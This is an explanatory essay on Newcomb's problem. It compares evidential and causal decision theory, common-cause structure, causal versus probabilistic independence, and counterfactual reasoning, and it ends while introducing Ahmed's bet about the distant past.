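# Newcomb's Problem and the Consistency of Treating Choice as Independent of Prediction

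## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of calculating

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A chooser faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Before she chooses, a predictor with a very good record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows this setup but not the forecast.

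William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". One principle is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and the other is to choose an act that does better than its rival whatever state the world is in. The two principles agree in most decisions, but Newcomb's problem interested Nozick because they seem to conflict there.

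People tend to find the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they disagree about what it is. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to solve it. Eighty-nine would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and the other 17 thought the conditions were impossible or the predictor could not exist. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39 per cent favoured two boxes and 31 per cent favoured one.

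### The order of events and the predictor's accuracy

The predictor examines the chooser, makes its forecast, and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. She then thinks about her choice. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that she must have ample time to deliberate at this stage, because any earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast. Once the boxes are ready, her thoughts cannot change what they contain. Nozick added the rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin.

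The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that it forecast one-boxing, given that the chooser takes one box, and also the probability that it forecast two-boxing, given that she takes both. This is a stronger condition than being right most of the time. If 99 choosers in every 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing will be right 99 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Such a predictor has no skill, and its record would give nobody a reason to take one box.

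The chooser must also have no private reason to think she is an exception. Neal discusses a contestant who studies philosophy and knows that the predictor asked only whether she does, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, which makes her problem a different and much easier one.

### Two readings of expected utility

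To find the expected utility of an act, list the states the world might be in, write down how good the outcome of the act would be in each state, multiply each of these utilities by the probability of the state, and add up the results. With two states, S₁ and S₂, that gives:

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂)

Here U is the utility of an outcome, and for simplicity each dollar counts as one unit of it. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are these:

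| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* frames the dispute as a disagreement about how to read the phrase "the probability of S if A". Everyone accepts the table itself.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. The chooser asks how likely the million would be if she were to learn that she takes one box, and how likely if she were to learn that she takes both. The formula is:

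V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂)

If R is 0.99, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, which is $990,000. The expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, which is $11,000, so this calculation favors one-boxing by $979,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several formulations, and the simplest for present purposes is the one David Lewis gave in 1981. The states are now hypotheses, K₁, K₂ and so on, each a full account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. She weights each hypothesis by the probability she gives it outright, without conditioning on the act:

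U(A) = P(K₁) × U(A and K₁) + P(K₂) × U(A and K₂)

In Newcomb's problem, the two such hypotheses are that the million is in the box whichever act she performs, and that it is absent whichever act she performs. Let q be the probability of the first. One-boxing then has an expected utility of q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has an expected utility of q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is exactly $1,000, whatever the value of q. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give the general proof that two-boxing has this advantage whatever the chooser believes about the contents of the box.

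A few values of q side by side show where the two theories part.

| Calculation | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, R = 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, q = 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| CDT, q = 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT, q = 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

EDT's figure for one box is the same as CDT's at q = 0.99, and its figure for both boxes is the same as CDT's at q = 0.01. So the two theories agree on the arithmetic within each cell. EDT uses a different probability of the million for each act, because each act would be evidence about what the predictor did, while CDT uses the same probability for both, because neither act affects whether the million is there.

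The two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, though the near-infallible predictor of the usual telling makes the story more striking. EDT favours one box when R × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. If the large prize is M and the small one K, the threshold is ½ + K/(2M), so a large prize only ten times the small one would raise it to 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6. Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner had calculated the threshold and were content to take one box at any accuracy from 0.5005 upwards.

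### The dominance argument

One argument for two-boxing uses no probabilities. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque box brings nothing. The contents are already fixed, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more in either case. An act that does better than another in every state *dominates* it, and by this argument, choosing the dominated act is irrational.

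The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a version in which the chooser has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and will signal to her which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the chooser can take the advice without waiting for the signal, or even without having such a friend.

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that dominance reasoning is unsound when applied without restriction. Spencer and Wells describe a moviegoer who parks her car and meets an extortionist. He demands $10 to leave her windshield intact. If she refuses, he will smash it, and a new one costs $1,000. Suppose the two possible states are that the windshield is broken when she returns and that it is whole. In either state, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid. Not paying therefore dominates paying, but she should pay, because refusing would cause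 the windshield to be broken.

Whether an act is dominant also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set out Newcomb's problem with a different pair of states, "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". If the predictor is correct, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing brings $1,000. If the predictor is mistaken, one-boxing brings nothing and two-boxing brings $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. Since the story and the payoffs haven't changed, someone who argues from dominance must justify dividing the possibilities by what is in the box.

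The usual reason is that the states must be independent of the acts. This requirement correctly rules out the moviegoer's reasoning, but it leaves open what sort of independence is meant. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, but not probabilistically independent, because learning the choice would change their probability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats EDT and CDT as two ways of specifying this requirement, with each camp convinced that the other has made the same kind of mistake as the moviegoer.

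### Holding the prediction fixed

The causal calculation uses the same q to evaluate both acts. An *independence-based procedure* is any decision procedure that gives the earlier prediction the same probability whichever act is being evaluated. CDT is the main example.

A chooser who follows such a procedure need not doubt the predictor's skill. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) held that one should bet against the million being there after taking both boxes, but bet that it is there after taking only one. He saw no cause for regret in this, because acting differently could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts. Lewis similarly called EDT in general "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that under it, people act to get good news about matters they can't control.

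The procedure allows q to change while the chooser thinks, but at any given moment she must use the same value for both acts. If she regards herself as equally likely to take one box or two, the probability of the million is 0.5. If she becomes nearly certain that she will take both, and R is 0.99, it falls to about 0.01. These changes don't affect the recommendation in Newcomb's problem, because the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher at every value of q, but they can matter a great deal in problems where no act dominates.

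If the choice has no effect on the prediction, the ordinary explanation for why they match so well is a *common cause*, a factor that influences both and so correlates them although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach about a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each of them then has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10 per cent. Each actor is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. Someone who hears that the leading lady is ill can raise their estimate of the chance that the leading man is ill from 17 per cent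 to about 43. Curing her, however, would not help him. And someone who already knows whether the food was bad learns nothing more about his health from hearing that she is ill.

In Newcomb's problem, the counterpart of the bad food is whatever the predictor detected when it examined the chooser, such as her character, her habits of reasoning, or the condition of her brain. Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. The state the student measures leads to both the forecast and, later, the choice. The comparison with the actors has an obvious weakness, because people do not decide to get food poisoning, least of all by reasoning about what their illness would indicate.

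### Three senses of inconsistency

Critics of CDT often call it inconsistent, and they have had different faults in mind.

One objection is that the chooser contradicts the story if she grants that the predictor is right 99 times in 100 but then weighs her options as though the forecast would be the same whichever she took. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's decisions must cohere with her other psychological states over time, that this coherence ties her choice and the prediction to a common cause, and that the standard argument for two-boxing is therefore mistaken. In reply to a related worry, Neal argues that a forecast can depend on the choice in probability without depending on it causally, so CDT can accept that the predictor is skilled. Both sides take the story to be coherent. Gardner's 17 doubters did not, and if they were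 right, there would be no question for either theory to answer.

A different complaint is that a person's verdicts can shift over time or with how choices are grouped, so that she approves a whole plan but rejects one of its steps when she reaches it. Several of Gardner's correspondents showed this pattern without any theory to prompt them. They would try to settle on one box if the prediction had not yet been made, but would take both if it had, even though the payoffs and their wishes were the same in both cases. This need not involve believing a contradiction at any moment, and it may even be sensible, since they can influence the prediction only before it is made.

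The last charge, made by some critics, is that a causal decision theorist will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of offers that are each acceptable to the agent when made but together guarantee a loss. This is narrower than the familiar complaint that one-boxers end up richer. In the standard problem, a two-boxer always leaves with at least $1,000, while a one-boxer leaves with nothing if the predictor is wrong. To show that a two-boxer accepts a sure loss, a critic therefore has to add something to the problem, such as a side bet, a fee or a second choice.

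## Causal independence and probabilistic independence

The prediction is *causally independent* of the choice if the choice has no causal influence on it. The prediction meets this condition if it would stay the same whether someone forced the chooser to take one box or both, without disturbing anything else. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formalizes this idea with one equation for each variable, listing that variable's causes. To calculate the effect of an act, Sjölander replaces the equation that determines the act with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

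*Probabilistic independence* concerns information instead of influence. Write y for the choice and g for the prediction. The prediction is probabilistically independent of the choice if

P(g | y) = P(g)

for every prediction g and every act y whose probability is greater than zero. The joint probability P(y, g) is then simply P(y) × P(g).

Neither kind of independence implies the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, although the first toss has no influence on the second. For the opposite case, Stalnaker pointed out that a probabilistic dependence can have a causal part and a non-causal part, which may cancel out. Suppose that people with a certain illness have a 40 per cent chance of fainting in any week, and everyone else has a 20 per cent chance. Everyone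 with the illness, and nobody else, takes a pill that halves their risk. Both groups then have a 20 per cent chance of fainting, so learning that someone takes the pill doesn't change the probability that she will faint, even though the pill lowers her risk.

### A table of joint probabilities

Newcomb's problem resembles the coin more than the pill. Suppose that half of all choosers have a trait that inclines them towards one box. The predictor detects the trait without error and forecasts one-boxing for exactly the people who have it. Of those with the trait, 99 in 100 do take one box, and of those without it, 99 in 100 take both. The joint probabilities are these:

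| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecasts one-boxing | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Predictor forecasts two-boxing | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The predictor correctly identifies 99 per cent of one-boxers (0.495 ÷ 0.5) and the same share of two-boxers. If the prediction were probabilistically independent of the choice, each of the four inner cells would be 0.25.

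If an intervention made everyone take both boxes, it would not change anyone's trait or the prediction made about them, so half of the choosers would still find the million. The same would be true if it made everyone take one box. The prediction is therefore causally independent of the choice, and the strong correlation in the table comes entirely from the trait, which is a common cause of both.

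Sjölander distinguishes two easily confused averages. E(U | A = a) is the average utility among people who actually perform act a, and E(U(a)) is what the average utility would be if an intervention made everybody perform it. In the table, actual one-boxers average $990,000 and actual two-boxers average $11,000. The average would be $500,000 if everybody were made to one-box and $501,000 if everybody were made to two-box. Sjölander defines EDT as maximising the first kind of average and CDT as maximising the second, in each case according to the agent's own model of her situation. All four figures come from the same causal model and probabilities, so a follower of CDT can accept every number in the table, including the 99 per cent.

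### What a skilled predictor rules out

She cannot accept the table and also hold that the prediction is probabilistically independent of her choice. The predictor's accuracy for each choice is the probability of a correct forecast given that choice. Under probabilistic independence, conditioning on the choice makes no difference, so the two accuracies are the overall probabilities of the two forecasts and must add up to 1. Two accuracies of 0.99 add up to 1.98, so no joint distribution with those accuracies can make the prediction probabilistically independent of her choice.

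The same argument rules out any accuracy above one half that holds for both choices, unless the chooser is certain to perform one of the acts. In that case, the accuracy for the other act is conditional on an event with probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability gives it no value. Independence then holds trivially, because the choice does not vary.

The 99 per cent accuracy must apply to each choice separately. The unskilled predictor that always forecasts two-boxing has an accuracy of 0 for one-boxers and 1 for two-boxers, however good its overall record. These two accuracies add up to 1, and its forecasts are probabilistically independent of the choices. According to Neal, Isaac Levi interpreted the stipulated high accuracy as overall accuracy in 1975, and concluded that the problem had no determinate solution. On that reading he was right, since overall accuracy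 doesn't fix the conditional probabilities that EDT needs.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) applies the 0.5005 threshold to the average of the chooser's two conditional degrees of belief that the prediction is correct. If she regards the prediction and her choice as probabilistically independent, this average is exactly 0.5. So in every version of the problem where EDT and CDT disagree, the chooser regards the prediction and her choice as correlated.

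### Fearful and Realist

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the dispute persists because the story conflates two incompatible games. Benford had published papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb himself would take one box, because he saw no sense in fighting "a God-like being".

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. In both games the players set probabilities instead of directly picking an act or a forecast. Fearful thinks that the predictor controls its own accuracy, P(g | y), and that the chooser controls only how likely she is to take each option, P(y). The joint probability is

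P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Let p be the probability with which the chooser takes one box. If the accuracy is 0.99, her expected payoff in Fearful's game is p × $990,000 + (1 − p) × $11,000. She does best by setting p to 1, which means taking one box for certain.

Realist starts from the fact that the forecast is already made and that the chooser doesn't know what it is. He infers that she can give her acts whatever probabilities she likes, and that these will be the same whichever forecast the predictor made. The predictor controls only P(g). In this game,

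P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g) = P(y) × P(g)

If p is the probability that the chooser takes only one box and q is the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The chooser cannot affect q, so she does best by taking both boxes (p = 0).

A later version of Wolpert and Benford's paper considers three hybrids of the games that could be the real Newcomb's problem. The first gives each player the powers they have in both games. This is contradictory, because if the predictor is perfect, the chooser's probabilities fix P(g), which the predictor is supposed to set. The second gives the chooser her powers from Fearful's game and the predictor its powers from Realist's, which is just Realist's game again. The third lets the chooser set P(y) independently of the forecast while the predictor sets its own accuracy. This is also impossible,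 because if she takes both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the forecast was, the predictor cannot be perfect, so her choice would limit the accuracy it is supposed to set.

Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies which game is being played. They argue that dominance and maximising expected utility then do not conflict, because Fearful and Realist each maximise expected utility in their own game. They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, because the games are incompatible at almost any accuracy. The games are indeed incompatible, but Fearful's best choice still depends on whether the accuracy is above 0.5005.

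The mathematics is correct, but the factorisation doesn't explain the difference between the games, because any joint distribution can be factorised both ways. For example, in the table above, P(g) is 0.5 for each forecast, and the probability that someone takes one box is 0.99 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 0.01 if it forecast two-boxing. This gives the joint distribution as P(y | g) × P(g), and the predictor is still 99% accurate. The correlation disappears only under Realist's further assumption that P(y | g) is the same for every g.

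Neal objects that Realist's game discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. This objection is decisive against the game as an account of what two-boxers believe. If the forecast carries no information about the choice, EDT also recommends two boxes, and the two sides no longer disagree. Realist's assumption also doesn't follow from the chooser's ignorance of the forecast. Her ignorance prevents her from deliberately matching her choice to the forecast, but a common cause can produce the match without her knowledge.

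Realist's assumption would be true of some unusual choosers. Neal describes a population in which everyone chooses with a randomising device whose output the predictor cannot foresee. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. But a chooser who knows she has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing, whatever her device's output. For her, the predictor is certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both, so the two accuracies again add up to 1. Her game is very like Realist's, and given what she has inferred, taking both boxes would pay more according to both EDT and CDT. Nozick's rule against choosing at random keeps such people out of the standard problem. Neal thinks the rule has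 no good motivation, but adds that people facing the standard problem have no reason to randomise anyway.

### A prediction made after the choice

Wolpert and Benford's equations have no variable for time, which they take to show that the order of events doesn't matter. The predictor could make its "prediction" after the choice, using data it collected later, or in the extreme case it could watch the choice being made. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can observe his choice accurately, while Realist would assume that he can hide his choice so well that the predictor has to guess. Wolpert and Benford think this version shows how starkly the two sets of assumptions differ.

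Lewis also thought that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice does not affect the prediction. Making the prediction in advance is one good way to ensure this. A predictor that watches the choice violates the condition, even if its probabilities are the same as before.

Suppose a camera records which option the chooser takes, misreading 1 per cent of choices of each kind, and a machine then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty according to the recording. If half the choosers take one box, the joint probabilities of choice and "prediction" are the same as those in the table. But now an intervention that made everyone take one box would leave 99 per cent of them with the million. CDT therefore recommends one box when a camera produces the table, and two when a trait produces it. Since the table is the same in both cases, it must omit something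 that CDT's recommendation depends on.

Wolpert and Benford leave out causation because they consider it controversial and unnecessary for their solution. In a note, however, they acknowledge that the choice influences the prediction if one reads Fearful's diagram causally. They add that to express this in conventional game theory, the chooser would have to move first, which contradicts the story. If one reads the diagram as a statement about correlation only, it fits the story well, but then a causal decision theorist has no reason to calculate as Fearful does. Both diagrams lack a third variable for the common cause, which Sjölander's method requires whenever two variables in a model share a cause.

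### Lewis's unconditional credences

Lewis had already addressed the suspicion that CDT overlooks the correlation in his 1981 paper. In the passage Neal quotes against Wolpert and Benford, Lewis called it "essential" to weight the dependency hypotheses (the K's in his formula for CDT) by the chooser's unconditional credences (degrees of belief), C(K), and not by her credences conditional on the act, C(K | A).

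Suppose a chooser's beliefs match the table, and let K be the hypothesis that the million is in the box whichever act she performs. Her credence in K is 0.99 given that she takes one box, and 0.01 given that she takes both. She thinks each act equally likely, so her unconditional credence in K is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. These three credences are consistent. When she evaluates each act with Lewis's formula, she uses the unconditional credence to weight K. She would contradict herself only if she also believed that the probability of the million given that she takes one box was 0.5, and the formula doesn't require her to believe that.

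CDT does use conditional probabilities for things the act can influence. The version that Brian Skyrms published in 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out alongside Lewis's, divides the relevant facts into those outside the agent's influence, K₁, K₂ and so on, and those within it, C₁, C₂ and so on. The expected utility of act A is

Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ and A) × U(Cⱼ and Kᵢ and A)

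The formula conditions only the probabilities of the C's, not those of the K's, on the act, because the act may help bring the C's about. In the fainting example, the K's specify whether someone has the illness, and the C's whether she faints. The formula counts in the pill's favor that it halves the risk of fainting for people who are ill, even though taking the pill and fainting are uncorrelated overall.

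Lewis regarded the Prisoner's Dilemma as a pair of Newcomb problems, in which each prisoner's partner acts as the predictor. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines the thousand. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand even if the prisoners are certain that they will decide alike. Even if this advice seems perverse, it cannot rest on a belief that the two decisions are uncorrelated, because Lewis grants that the correlation may be perfect.

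### Two parts of independent free choice

Some physicists define a free choice in a way that would rule out the correlation between choice and prediction. Several well-known arguments conclude that no theory could predict measurements better than quantum theory, and they assume that experimenters freely choose what to measure. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) calls the usual form of this assumption *independent free choice* and separates it into two parts. Both concern everything outside the decision's future light cone, that is, everything a signal from the decision could not reach without travelling faster than light. The counterfactual part is that all of this would have been the same if the agent had decided otherwise. The statistical part is that none of it is correlated with the decision.

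A > Q means "if the agent performed A, Q would be true", where Q is any fact outside the light cone. The counterfactual part implies that P(A > Q) = P(Q), and the statistical part is that P(Q | A) = P(Q). Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast before the choice, so the forecast is one of these facts. Because a skilled predictor's forecast is correlated with the choice, the statistical part implies that nobody who faces such a predictor chooses freely.

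CDT needs only the counterfactual part of independent free choice, though Fourny holds that it assumes the whole. Stalnaker's formulation of CDT weights each outcome by P(A > S), where S is a state such as the million being in the box. To use a single probability q for both acts, it needs P(A > S) to equal P(S). Allan Gibbard and William Harper built this into their terminology. As Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, they defined a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts just when it would obtain under one if and only if it would obtain under the other. CDT does not use the statistical part. If that part were also true, P(S | A) would equal P(S), and EDT and CDT would give the same advice.

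The charge of contradiction might still succeed if nobody could accept the counterfactual part without the statistical part. Fourny argues that the two are tied together. If a decision is uncorrelated with something else, every combination of their possible values has some probability and so occurs in some possible world. Lewis measured the closeness of worlds by how much of space and time they share, so the closest world with a different decision is one where the other thing is unchanged. Baczyk and Fourny (2021), in *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics*, add that statistical independence without counterfactual independence would require an undesirable fine-tuning. They then define free choice by the counterfactual part alone, and call it "Nashian" because in a Nash equilibrium each player considers changing their own move while everyone else's stays fixed.

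Both arguments infer counterfactual independence from the absence of correlation. Showing that CDT contradicts itself would require the converse inference, from counterfactual independence to the absence of correlation, which is invalid. We can treat the four inner cells of the table as possible worlds. If the closest world in which the chooser acts differently is always the other one in the same row, where the forecast is the same, then in all four worlds the forecast would have been the same whatever she did. Yet the predictor is still right about 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers. Fourny himself notes that the function that selects the closest world is a different mathematical object from the probability distribution over worlds.

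The charge of probabilistic contradiction therefore fails against CDT. It succeeds against anyone who grants that the predictor is skilled but defends two-boxing on the ground that a free choice cannot be correlated with a past forecast, because those two claims are inconsistent. Lewis's version of CDT makes only the first claim, so a two-boxer who follows him can accept the correlation. She still has to defend the view that the opaque box would have had the same contents whichever act she had chosen.

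## What would have happened under the other choice

*Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) quotes the opening of Lewis's 1981 paper on CDT, which presents two kinds of conditional. One-boxers find indicative conditionals persuasive: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire, and if I take both, I will not. Two-boxers are persuaded by counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would happen if one acted in a certain way: if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both.

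Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, base a theory of rational choice on counterfactuals. Someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know how much she would get from either act, but they think she does know that she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On their view, then, anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

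Some one-boxers accept that they would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that anyone who decides on one box must acknowledge this. Other one-boxers think the counterfactual is false.

### The charge of contradictory results

Hoefer and colleagues are in the second group. Their argument has six steps:

1. The predictor's success is not luck. It follows from some law-like connection, so it would extend to choices that people could have made but didn't.
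2. There must therefore be telltale signs of the choice at the time of the interview, which belong to a causal process that includes the chooser's own reasoning.
3. A decision is rational only if it coheres with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions. A rational chooser's decision therefore depends on her psychological make-up.
4. The same make-up influences the predictor, who fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
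5. The choice and the contents are therefore not independent. If a successful one-boxer had taken both boxes, her make-up would have been different, the predictor would almost certainly have noticed, and she would have received $1,000.
6. The dominance argument assumes that the contents would have been the same. It therefore promises her $1,001,000, a sum that the story allows players to win only when the predictor makes a mistake.

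Hoefer and colleagues conclude that treating the choice as independent of the interview "leads to contradictory results". They concede that taking both boxes would be the rational choice if the predictor had merely been lucky.

A two-boxer can accept the first four steps, which describe a common cause. A common cause alone doesn't justify the fifth step, just as curing the poisoned leading lady would not have helped the leading man. Hoefer and colleagues rely on rationality to justify it. They treat the interview and the choice as parts of one process, like the halves of a golf swing, so a rational person could not change the end without changing the beginning. But coherence doesn't rule out as many choices as their argument requires. A player who wants money and believes that the contents are settled can take both boxes without any conflict among her beliefs and desires. Whether that belief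 should lead her to take both is the point in dispute.

### The perfect predictor and the substitute player

Hoefer and colleagues further challenge the counterfactual by considering a perfect predictor. Gibbard and Harper held that their argument for taking both boxes applies unchanged in that case. But every player then receives either $1,000,000 or $1,000, never $1,001,000. Hoefer and colleagues infer that a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have received $1,000. Since an ordinary predictor differs from a perfect one only in its rare errors, they say the same about nearly all one-boxers who face it.

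An outcome that never occurs can still be what would have occurred if someone had acted differently. Suppose a barometer's needle never points to "storm" in fine weather, and the laws of nature guarantee this as long as nobody tampers with the instrument. If someone had pushed the needle to "storm" on a fine day, the weather would have stayed fine.

Hoefer and colleagues could answer that pushing the needle bypasses the barometer's mechanism, whereas a perfect predictor foresees the choice however the player reaches it, even if she changes her mind at the last second. The strength of this answer depends on what "perfect" means. If it means that the past and the laws of nature together rule out an error, an error is still logically possible, and a counterfactual may describe a world in which those laws fail. The two-boxer's counterfactual would face a serious problem only if an error were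 logically impossible, for example because the story defined the forecast as whatever the player goes on to do. But then the forecast would no longer be a separate event completed before she chose.

In the substitute player case, a player falls ill after her interview, just before the show, and a friend whose choice nobody has predicted takes her place. Everyone agrees that the friend should take both boxes and hope that the sick player was a firm one-boxer. Hoefer and colleagues object that, by the dominance argument, the original player should also take both boxes, and for the same reason, as if the predictor were irrelevant.

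The substitute and the original player get the same advice but should have different expectations. When the substitute decides to take both boxes, she learns nothing about what they contain. When the original player decides to take both, she should expect the opaque box to be empty, and CDT lets her expect it. The case also helps the two-boxer in one respect. If the sick player was a firm one-boxer, her friend gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than the player herself would have taken from the same boxes. A one-boxer has to say that the player, unlike her friend, could not have had the extra $1,000 as well as the million, because the past would have been different if the player had been going to take both boxes, and the million would not have been there.

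### Small miracles and backtracking

Lewis's 1979 account of counterfactuals denies such claims in ordinary contexts. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A is true. If A describes an act that did not take place, those worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle occurs, meaning a violation of our laws of nature just large enough to produce the act. Afterwards everything follows our laws again.

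*Causal Decision Theory Is False* (Ahmed 2010) gives the example of Richard Nixon's washing machine. Nixon doesn't press the button. In the closest worlds where he does, history matches ours until an extra neuron fires in his brain. He then presses the button, the machine runs normally, and his clothes are ready an hour later. So his clothes would have been ready if he had pressed the button.

If a one-boxer found the million, then in the closest possible worlds where she takes both boxes, the interview and the forecast are the same and the million is still there. In those worlds, a neuron fires that did not actually fire, and she takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000.

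A backtracking counterfactual instead lets the past differ to fit the choice. If she had taken both boxes, she would have been a different sort of person at the interview, and the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. Lewis allowed this reading in special contexts, which phrases such as "what would have had to have been the case" often signal. The philosopher Terence Horgan defended it for Newcomb's problem in 1981. On his reading, a world where the predictor is still correct is closer to ours than one that preserves as much of the past as possible.

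Horgan also anticipated a dilemma that Hoefer and colleagues raise against Lewis. If the small miracle affects the prediction, the opaque box is empty, as they claim. If it doesn't, the predictor has made a mistake, which conflicts with the stipulation that it predicts successfully.

A two-boxer can accept the second alternative. The predictor correctly forecasts 99 of every 100 one-boxers. On Lewis's account, if each of the 100 had taken both boxes instead, the forecasts would have been the same, so the predictor would have been wrong about 99 of them and right about one. This is consistent with the stipulated accuracy of 99 per cent, which covers only the choices people actually make. To get a contradiction, Hoefer and colleagues must add that the predictor would also have been right about the choices people didn't make. They assume this in their first step, but it is just the backtracking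 counterfactual reworded, and a two-boxer has no reason to grant it as part of the story.

Another objection is that a last-second miracle would make the one-boxer act against her whole psychological history, and therefore irrationally. That may be true, but the counterfactual is about how much money she would have had, and an irrational impulse to take both boxes could have brought her the extra $1,000 just as a rational decision could.

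Michael Dummett took a different view, which Hoefer and colleagues quote with approval. In his version the large prize is $10,000. After taking one box, he wrote, he might be entitled to say that he would have got $11,000 by taking both, but "that is only a remark about our use of counterfactual conditionals". Before choosing, he argued, he would be a fool to disregard the high probability that if he takes both boxes he will get only $1,000. Dummett does not dispute the two-boxer's counterfactual, but he denies that it should guide deliberation. His view avoids the difficulties with miracles but gives up the charge of contradiction. A person can consistently believe both Lewis's indicative conditional and his counterfactual, so the remaining disagreement is about which of them matters to someone who is still deciding.

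### A bet on the distant past

On Lewis's account, if you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same and the laws of nature would have been different. This causes no trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs don't depend on the laws, but it matters in a bet Ahmed devised, where they do.

Suzie is a determinist who believes that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything she will do. She also believes that she acts freely. Billy offers her a choice of two bets on a proposition P, and she chooses by raising or lowering her hand. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand.

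| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Lower hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

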